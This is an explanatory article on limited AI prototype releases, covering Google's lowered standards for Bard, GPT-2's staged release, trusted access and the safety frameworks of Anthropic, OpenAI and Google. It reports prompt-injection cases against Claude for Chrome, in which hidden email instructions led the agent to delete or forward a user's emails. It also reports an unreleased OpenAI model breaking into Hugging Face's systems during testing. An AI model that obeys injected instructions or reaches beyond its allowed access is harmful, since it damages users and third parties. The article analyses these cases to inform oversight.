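# Limited prototype releases and product safety standards at large AI companies

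## What a limited release is and what it can relax

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google, alarmed by the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, might release some early AI prototypes under lower trust-and-safety standards than usual. According to Gizmodo's *Google Is Working Behind the Scenes to Protect Search From ChatGPT*, at most about 500,000 people would use these prototypes, and they would see a warning that the model could produce false or offensive statements.

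Google planned a limited release, meaning a release of an AI system to a restricted set of people outside the company. A general release is open to anyone who signs up or pays. Many limited releases involve a prototype, a version that outsiders try before it meets the company's full release standards for official products, which are those it sells or gives away under its normal name. Companies tend to label prototypes as experiments, previews or betas. Google's figure of 500,000 is a user cap, a limit on how many people or organisations may take part.

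"Lower standards" can mean several things, which are easier to tell apart if you know roughly how a model becomes a product.

### From model to product

Developers start by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of text and other data, then train a model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this stage pre-training and its result a base model. A base model has learned a great deal about the world, but developers have not yet trained it to be a helpful assistant or to refuse requests for malware.

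In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they object to. Most of what users experience as refusal comes from this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until they get the results they want.

The model is only one part of the product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A product may also include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones. Because a classifier is separate from the model, a company can switch it off for the users in a limited release and leave it on for everyone else. Trained refusals are harder to change because they are part of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and changing them takes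 more training.

A trust-and-safety team develops most of the rules that refusals and classifiers enforce. The profession began before chatbots, at online services that had to decide what their users could post and do. *What We Do*, a page from the field's professional association, TSPA, describes people who develop and enforce policies on acceptable behaviour and content. It also includes staff who handle fraud or answer law enforcement requests, and engineers who automate the rules.

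Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards team works on Claude, its family of models. The team writes the usage policy and advises the people who train the model. Before a release, it tests whether the model keeps to the policy on subjects like self-harm, whether it could give real help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and whether its answers are biased. After the release, it runs classifiers on live conversations, warns or bans users, and searches for abuse that shows up only across many conversations. In one case, the team found during testing that a tool for operating a computer could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, it built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

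A company's trust-and-safety standards are its rules on harmful, false, biased or abusive output and use, together with the tests a product must pass before release. Its safeguards, which enforce the rules, are refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans.

Someone also has to approve the release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a powerful model, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The document is a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers also commonly publish a system card or model card, which reports a model's tests, limits and risks.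 Much of this is still voluntary, so a company can often both set the standard and decide who gets a version that falls short of it.

### The stages of outside access

Companies usually give outsiders access gradually. They first invite a few testers. They may then admit applicants from a waitlist in batches, offer a preview that any customer can try, and finally make a general release. A staged release is a plan that widens access in this way, with a decision before each step. Some companies make it a policy to release systems early and step by step to learn from real use, which they call iterative deployment.

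The names of the release stages vary. Google Cloud, Google's business computing arm, uses "early access" for a closed group of invited testers, who may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. An "alpha" is also usually by invitation, while a "beta" is open to more testers. Alphas and betas each last about six months on average. "General availability" means that all customers can use the product and that it comes with a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about how well the service will run. These labels describe stability and technical support. A customer can infer from the label "beta" that a chatbot may break or change, but not whether its filters are weaker than usual.

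Claude for Chrome went through most of the sequence. The extension lets Anthropic's model read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. The first step came on 26 August 2025, when Anthropic gave 1,000 Max plan subscribers access and opened a waitlist (PPC Land, 2025). The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. Before the pilot, testers deliberately tried to make the system misbehave so that Anthropic could fix the faults, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that across 123 test cases, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them.

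In November 2025 Anthropic ran a different test comparing the protections from the start of the pilot with improved ones. On one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate of attacks fell from 10.7% to 2.0%. Anthropic then opened the extension as a beta to everyone on the Max plan. The general release followed in 2026, on all paid plans. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that by then a harder set of attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against Anthropic's newer models with all the safeguards running. The three tests differ, so their results can't be compared directly with one another. Anthropic evaluated its own safeguards in all three, but it published results each time it widened access.

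When companies bring in outsiders before a product is finished, it is usually because laboratory tests miss things. Anthropic gave this reason for the Chrome pilot, saying its own staff could not reproduce all the sites people visit and all the requests they make. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly recommends widening access gradually so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and adjust their safeguards before they open a model fully.

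### GPT-2 and the first staged release of a language model

The practice got much of its vocabulary from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text with a page or more of coherent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. The company therefore held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and published a smaller one with 117 million.

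In May 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions only with partners who worked on AI and security. It said the pauses between releases would give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and evaluate what each release had done. Before the May release, it considered, among other things, how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others would build something similar, and what evidence of use it could find. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that all four sizes were out within nine months and that the approach set off a debate among researchers.

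OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by the strength of the model, letting anyone download the small version while only a selected few got the larger ones. A user cap like Google's, by contrast, requires the company to keep the model on its own computers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

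Rivals can also end a staged release. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane argues that staged release depends on coordination, since holding a model back achieves little if somebody else publishes an equivalent. Others, including an undergraduate, set out to reproduce GPT-2, and the model was replicable enough that secrecy achieved little more than a delay. With its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and let researchers and developers use the model through an online platform. Most limited releases since then have worked this way.

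### What a company can relax

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide a decision about access into who gets it, what kind they get, and which part of the model it covers. A limited release limits access to a smaller group. The company decides separately whether to lower its standards for that group. Google, for example, says that some Maps Platform releases go only to a limited group of customers even though it considers them ready for production. A company might do this because it is short of computing power or wants to start in one country.

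If a company lowers its standards for a limited release, it may lower the one for quality and content. The system then gives wrong or offensive answers to ordinary questions more often than the company would accept in an official product. Google's 2022 plan was of this kind, according to press reports.

A limited release may also relax the safeguards against misuse. For example, the official product might refuse a request for working code to break into a network, while the limited version answers it. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes a case in which the safeguards are almost the only difference. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, which is for the general public, has safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Giving users a less restricted version after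 checking who they are and what they want it for is called trusted access.

Loosened safeguards are a different kind of problem from poor quality, and poor quality can even reduce the risk they create. A model that often gets its facts wrong is less useful to someone trying to cause harm, so lifting the safeguards on a very accurate model is more serious than lifting them on an inaccurate one.

Third, a company can relax the review and the paperwork: how long the assessment takes, who has to sign off, and what the company publishes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) described pressure to do this after ChatGPT's success. Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms, and employees at Meta were urging their company to approve AI products faster. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Google overruled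 a risk assessment in March 2023, the month it launched its chatbot Bard. A shortened review is hard to detect from outside. It might not make the product worse, but it leaves people with less reason to believe the product is good.

A company can relax any one of these and keep the others. Anthropic loosened safeguards for Mythos 5.1 but still published a system card that covers both versions and includes results from external testers.

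The Chrome pilot is harder to classify. Anthropic removed no protections and added some, such as blocking financial sites and asking the user to confirm purchases. But Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, and it gave 1,000 people access while about one in nine test attacks still succeeded. The pilot probably belongs under the quality standard. It also shows that a prototype can fall short of the standard because its protections are not yet good enough, even if none have been removed.

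### Who can be harmed

A prototype can harm the person who tries it. In one test of Anthropic's Chrome extension, before new defences were added, a malicious email claimed that messages needed deleting for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. This would be unpleasant for a real tester, but testers choose to take part, and the company can warn them in advance. They can also keep the prototype away from anything important and stop using it.

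Third-party harm is harm to people who don't use the product. For example, someone might use a prototype to write a convincing fake message from a bank, and a stranger who reads it might type in a password. The stranger never saw a warning label and had no chance to decline the risk. Most of the dangers OpenAI listed for GPT-2 in 2019 were third-party harms, so a notice to the model's users would have done little to prevent them.

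A lower content standard mainly affects testers, who receive the false or offensive answers, although a false answer can reach other people if a tester publishes it. Weaker safeguards against misuse mainly put third parties at risk. A less thorough review can put either group at risk because the company knows less about what it is releasing.

A single incident can also harm both testers and people outside the pilot. Anthropic gives the example of a hidden instruction that makes a browser agent forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an attacker. This exposes the private messages of both the tester and the people who wrote the emails, who may never have heard of the pilot.

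Capping the number of testers limits how many users a prototype can harm, but not how many third parties. With a cap of 1,000, at most 1,000 people can lose their own emails to the prototype, but a single tester with a spam list can use it to reach many thousands of strangers.

### Limited releases from 2019 to 2026

- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, the smallest first.
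- 2023: Microsoft and Google open their new chatbots, Bing Chat and Bard, to people on waitlists.
- 2025: Anthropic previews Claude for Chrome, an agent that acts in the user's browser, with 1,000 subscribers.
- 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

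## How Google set a lower bar for experiments in 2022 and 2023

Google had a working chatbot years before ChatGPT and turned down several proposals to let outsiders use it. The plan to give unfinished prototypes to 500,000 people at least partly reversed that policy.

### Why Google held its chatbots back

The chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns. His team first called it Meena, and Google described it in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused even a limited release on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. His account appears in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an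 opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023. The principles, which Google had announced in 2018, included a promise to build and test AI for safety.

Noam Shazeer joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. The two men asked Google to give outside researchers access, then to build the chatbot into its voice helper, Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. Google experimented with LaMDA in Assistant but did not offer the demo. When the pair prepared to leave, chief executive Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, which lets people chat with simulated characters. Shazeer later said they had decided they would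 "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Other Google researchers also left to start companies built on language models, including Cohere, Adept and Inflection AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Some who stayed were frustrated too. They felt Google never turned its best technology into products because it feared bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias.

Google responded in the Wall Street Journal report that a research prototype is a long way from a reliable product that people can safely use every day, and that it has to be more thoughtful about releases than a small startup does. It had reasons to worry about its reputation. In 2015 its Photos service had labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". A year later Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after less than a day, when users had goaded it into praising Hitler. Google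 also had more to lose than a startup, since search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Employees thought a chatbot could increase the company's liability for harmful answers, because it gives one answer in Google's name instead of listing ten links for the user to judge.

Timnit Gebru told the Washington Post that Google was slow because it had no business incentive strong enough to justify risking its reputation. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models ended her employment.

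Safety and reputation are hard to separate, because a chatbot that insults people damages both. But what happened next fits Gebru's account fairly well. Google's executives changed their minds within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the competition had changed far more than the technology in that time. However, Google said it had been improving LaMDA's safety and accuracy for years, and in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, it started giving consumers a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Without ChatGPT, Google would probably have continued with small experiments, but more slowly.

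### The code red

At first, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, held their position, telling a company-wide meeting in December 2022 that Google would not release a rival to ChatGPT any time soon. They did not want to risk Google's reputation on an unfinished chatbot that made things up, according to BGR's *Google is reportedly scrambling to match viral AI ChatGPT*.

On 21 December, the New York Times published the original report of this episode, *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business*. Grant and Metz (2022) wrote that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red", which they compared to pulling the fire alarm. It is not quite clear who declared it. A later New York Times article credited Pichai, who said he had not used the phrase himself but did not deny that the code red happened (Fortune, 2023).

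Pichai redirected the work of many groups. Google reassigned staff to help develop and release AI prototypes and products before a conference in May. They came from departments including research and Trust and Safety, which was responsible for keeping products within the rules.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that they should fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group that upheld the AI principles, attended and described the meeting to her staff. In a recording quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of an April 2023 New York Times article, she recalled Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Gennai added that some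 of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

### The plan for 500,000 users

Google executives discussed the plan at a meeting, and the New York Times obtained an audio recording of the meeting. Official products would presumably have kept the full standards. Outlets differ in how firm they make the plan sound. Gizmodo wrote that some early prototypes "could" ship with lower standards. According to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, the executives noted that they "may" set the limit of 500,000, and Li, in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, called it one possible approach. The cap was therefore an option that executives discussed rather than a policy.

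None of the three accounts gives a reason for the number. It was small for Google, since Google Assistant had a thousand times as many monthly users, more than 500 million. For most other companies it would have been a large product launch. ChatGPT had passed a million users in its first five days.

One executive warned in the meeting that the technology "can make stuff up", and that it could be biased or use toxic language. Another pointed out that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools. An internal memo discussed how to deploy advanced AI without harming users or society. A cap on users and a warning would let Google release the model sooner and limit how many people saw its mistakes, but would not make it more truthful. According to Gizmodo, some of the trials had begun by the time the article appeared.

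### How the bar came down

In the same month Gennai called a meeting of her group to discuss what compromises to make. Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for the public. Gennai advised that engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, like child safety, but that Google might not have time to wait for perfection in others. She suggested that a product might not need to reach 99% on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, and might launch at "80, 85 percent, or something". These figures come from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report that drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents.

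The report does not say how Google calculated the scores, so an 85% score may not mean that 15% of the answers are biased, and the gap between 99 and 85 could be large or small in practice. The scores do show that Google could lower one standard without changing another. Fairness is a slightly awkward standard to lower for an experiment, though, because doing so can harm people other than the testers. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to compare two job applicants, and it might mark one down for having a foreign-sounding name.

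Under the "green lane", Google also pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. According to slides that the New York Times described in January 2023, the company would look for ways to let development teams review their own work and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The New York Times reported, in an article that Coinlive reposted, that Google also encouraged researchers who specialised in AI safety to help speed up approvals.

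Many projects may have had little ethics review in the first place. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, products and customer deals at Google Cloud, and research in delicate areas like biometrics or children, which Gennai's team had to review.

The January slides also set different goals for different products. Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. For the search demonstration, the priorities were to get facts right, ensure safety and get rid of misinformation. The New York Times, in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald, described a lower bar for other upcoming services and products. In those, Google would try to curb hate and toxicity, danger and misinformation, rather than prevent them as it hoped to do in search.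 It planned, for example, to block certain words to avoid hate speech. A blocklist takes little effort and catches slurs, but it misses hateful text that contains no banned words.

In December, the executives had separated official products from prototypes, which would have had a cap on users. The slides instead separated search, Google's most valuable product, from nearly everything else. Some of the other projects were experiments, including a new version of AI Test Kitchen, but others were tools that Google meant to offer to software developers and businesses. The lower bar therefore now covered services that were not obviously prototypes, and it no longer automatically came with a cap on users. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the primary risks of the technology.

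Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's shortcomings as long as the company called it an "experiment".

### The decision to launch Bard

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Pichai described it as an "experimental conversational A.I. service", according to Fortune (2023). Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement.

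Before the public launch, Google asked its employees to try Bard, and Bloomberg saw screenshots of their messages to each other. One called it "a pathological liar". Another had asked how to land a plane and regularly received advice that would end in a crash, and a third got answers about scuba diving that they thought would probably lead to serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong on simple questions.

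The staff tests had produced specific, dangerous failures while Google still had time to act on them. Complaints like these don't show how often Bard failed, and people tend to share the worst answers they get. Others at Google thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation, which recommended blocking Bard's release. They believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. Accounts differ on how Gennai handled the evaluation. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

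Gennai wrote in reply to the New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration", and that continued training, guardrails and disclaimers had made the chatbot safer. She told Bloomberg that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of potential risks and passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who found it appropriate to proceed with "a limited experimental launch with continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers".

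Google replied in more general terms. Its spokesman Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles. He told the New York Times much the same, adding that Google used those principles and its "internal governance structures" to share AI advances responsibly with its users. The company also said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of internal debates over the risks of such systems.

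The two sides contradict each other on whether Gennai softened the evaluation, and nobody outside Google can settle that without the two drafts. They disagree less about the recommendation. In the replies the newspapers printed, Gennai did not deny removing it, and she gave a reason why it did not belong in the evaluation. It matters more whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers had wanted to stop the launch. Executives are entitled to weigh expert advice and reject it, but if these leaders did not know about the recommendation, they had a longer list of risks without the judgement of the people who had studied them.

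Google's leaders had hoped that calling Bard an experiment would make the public more forgiving. According to Gennai's explanation, the label also limited what the reviewers could recommend. This is somewhat circular, because worries about the risks led Google to make Bard an experiment, and the people with those worries then had no say in whether it should launch because it was an experiment. A company could reasonably ask less of an experiment than of a finished product, but somebody still has to be able to conclude that a particular experiment is a bad idea. By Gennai's account, only the senior leaders could decide that, and they were working under a chief executive who wanted releases.

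### What became of the cap and the label

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to selected users in the United States and the United Kingdom, who could join a waitlist. Google said the roll-out would be slow and gave no date for full public access, according to The Verge. Users had to be at least 18, as Smithsonian magazine's *Google Launches A.I. Chatbot* reported, and Google limited how much they could interact with the chatbot. It presented Bard as a complement to its search engine, not a replacement, which gave the search engine's reputation some protection from Bard's mistakes.

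These were real limits, but there is no public sign that 500,000 was one of them. Google may have had an internal ceiling for Bard, or it may have applied the cap to smaller trials such as those in AI Test Kitchen. A waitlist also limits access, since the company decides how many people to admit each week. But outsiders can hold a company to an announced cap, whereas the company can speed up a waitlist without anybody noticing. A waitlist has commercial uses as well. Greg Sterling, an analyst, told TechNewsWorld that a staggered release would let Google work out bugs deliberately, but also that limiting access helped the company control how people talked about Bard. He added that technology companies often launch products this way.

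Google's leaders were open about Bard being unfinished. John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was "really ready for a product yet", though he thought it was great for demonstrations. ITPro reported his remarks in *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

Google kept the label much longer than one would expect for a demonstration. In *An overview of Bard*, Google's explainer, Manyika and Hsiao (2023) still called it "an early experiment with generative AI" when they updated the document on 19 October 2023, seven months after the launch. By then Google had announced a version of its Assistant that would include Bard, alongside its new flagship phone. A writer at 9to5Google thought the announcement was rather high-profile and consumer-facing for an early experiment.

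In February 2024 Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and began selling a more powerful version for $20 a month. Google's *Bard becomes Gemini* said the free chatbot was by then available in over 40 languages and more than 230 countries and territories. Android Central's *Google rebrands Bard as Gemini* pointed out that the announcement no longer called the chatbot an experiment. Google told the outlet that, for the most part, only the name had changed.

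## Experimental labels and exceptions in companies' published safety commitments

Google used internal scores to judge Bard, so outsiders could not tell how far the experiment fell short. Large developers have since published safety frameworks, which anyone can compare with what the companies release. A limited release may still escape some requirements if those requirements cover only "public" or "major" releases, or if the company can make exceptions for people it trusts.

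The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI applies its own to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's framework has a similar focus and leaves other problems to documents like its usage policy. Releasing a chatbot that gives dangerous diving advice or rates job applicants lower for having foreign names would breach neither. A company could probably repeat Google's 2022 plan today without breaching either framework, as long as the prototype had no unusually dangerous abilities.

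### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all "publicly deployed models" and explains what Anthropic's models can do, how the company limits the dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

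A report must also include a model that only Anthropic uses if the company decides that it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from high-stakes misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage, or from the automation of research. This always applies to models that do large-scale research with full autonomy. The August 2026 report covered an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release it.

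The policy is less clear about previews, because it has no separate category for them and does not define "publicly deployed". A preview that any customer can try is presumably public, but a model released only to a few chosen companies is neither clearly public nor clearly internal. The classification matters for biological weapons, because an internal model's ability to help build one does not by itself trigger a report.

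In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a closed network of partners because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic still published a system card and a separate risk report, and both were online when WaveSpeed (2026) checked two weeks later. Future releases limited to partners might not come with these documents.

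In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into version 2.0 of the policy that trusted users may receive reduced safeguards. Systems open to everyone had to pass intensive red-teaming, but for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would instead require access controls and monitoring. In a plan published alongside that version, Anthropic said it would judge whether potential partners were trustworthy and their use beneficial. It called this vetting a "compensating control", meaning that vetting users makes up for the missing check on their requests. It also called the plan non-binding.

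Version 3.4 lists "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards" among the protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve. But it does not specify how users qualify as trusted, how many may be exempt, or for how long.

The policy as a whole has also become less binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in early versions, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be right, but the policy now relies more on Anthropic explaining its decisions than on a fixed standard.

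The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are a limited group, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of chats at 133 million. The disclosure informed the public about the gap, but only more than three months after it had closed.

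### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In the breach, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework on 1 September to rate its model Astra.

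OpenAI's framework applies to "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally, with no minimum number of users, so it covers previews of these models. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the change makes earlier safety reports out of date. Finally, it covers powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a big enough advance on earlier systems.

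OpenAI rates the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

Anthropic's policy describes an exemption from a safeguard for trusted users, while OpenAI's framework counts choosing the users as a safeguard in its own right, called "Trust-based Access". OpenAI has to argue that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the evidence for this, along with any other safeguards. The result can be much the same in practice, but OpenAI's approach at least requires somebody to make the case for a particular release, though the framework sets no standard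 of proof.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after version 2, welcomed the framework's attention to risks from internal use but argued that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. This omission affects more than trusted access.

OpenAI's commitment to publish its findings is narrower than its commitment to test. It covers "major deployments", a term the framework does not define. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied version 2, OpenAI promised findings with each frontier model release, which sounds broader. A preview for a few hundred people could require a full internal assessment without being "major" enough to require a public report.

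The framework can affect a model before anyone outside the company gets it, as happened with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra and was pausing internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework depends on the company judging a model's abilities correctly. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

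By November, OpenAI had divided its process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes external deployment as the point when models become available "more broadly" and includes no separate stage for small groups of outsiders.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
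| Public report | Regular reports on "publicly deployed models", plus an analysis of any that is significantly more capable | Findings for "major deployments" |
| Previews | No separate category; unclear for closed groups | Count if the model is a frontier model |
| Internal use | Counts if it adds significantly to misalignment or research-automation risks | Counts for powerful new agents, and for any model at the Critical level |
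| Trusted users | May be exempt from classifiers, with access controls | Vetting can itself serve as a safeguard |

Both companies also have separate documents for complying with the law. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised Anthropic's document for containing no binding provisions on internal deployments.

### Google's framework and the missing model card

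Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, sets "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework. A model at one of these levels could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. Version 2, from February 2025, required a governance body to approve a safety case before the "general availability" of a model that had reached such a level. Google itself decides when a model becomes generally available, so it could offer an experimental version to outsiders before that approval. Version 3, from September 2025, provides for reviews before external launches, and also before large-scale internal use if a model could greatly speed up AI research.

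Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, while version 2 was in force. It labelled the model experimental but also promoted it as its most capable yet, saying it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Google offered it first to paying subscribers and, within days, to all Gemini app users, without publishing a model card.

Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for the Gemini models, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it before the full launch. She also said Google had already done safety testing and red-teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

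Critics argued that Google had broken its public promises. In July 2023, Google joined other companies at the White House in pledging to publish reports on major public releases of models more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were supposed to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly fall under this pledge. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

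A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the model had been tested before its release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published a model card. It also did not answer Fortune's question about whether it had submitted the model to government evaluators in Britain or the United States, although it had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments.

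Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called such failures particularly disappointing because the companies had volunteered to produce the reports. His criticism wasn't limited to Google. OpenAI had released Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks before publishing the tool's system card, and critics had found Meta's report on its Llama 4 models short and vague.

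Google's best defence is that the White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn describe it, had no deadline, so a late report might still satisfy it. The experimental label is a weaker defence because the pledge covered public releases, and anyone with the Gemini app could use this model. Google also said it had finished its pre-release tests, so it did not need users' feedback to publish the results. A model card does go out of date if the model changes every few weeks, but Google could have dated the card and revised it.

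Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. The model became generally available only in June, so Google did not wait as long as Doshi had said it would.

The argument over what counts as a release continued. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. Google's practice improved in at least one prominent case. It published a model card with the launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, even though developers received the model as a preview.

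### How to tell whether the label is real

Like "beta", the label "experimental" can be an honest warning that a model may change or be withdrawn. But that possibility does not justify delaying a safety report if the general public can already use the model. A delay is justified only if the label reflects a difference in who uses the model or what they use it for, some of which outsiders can check.

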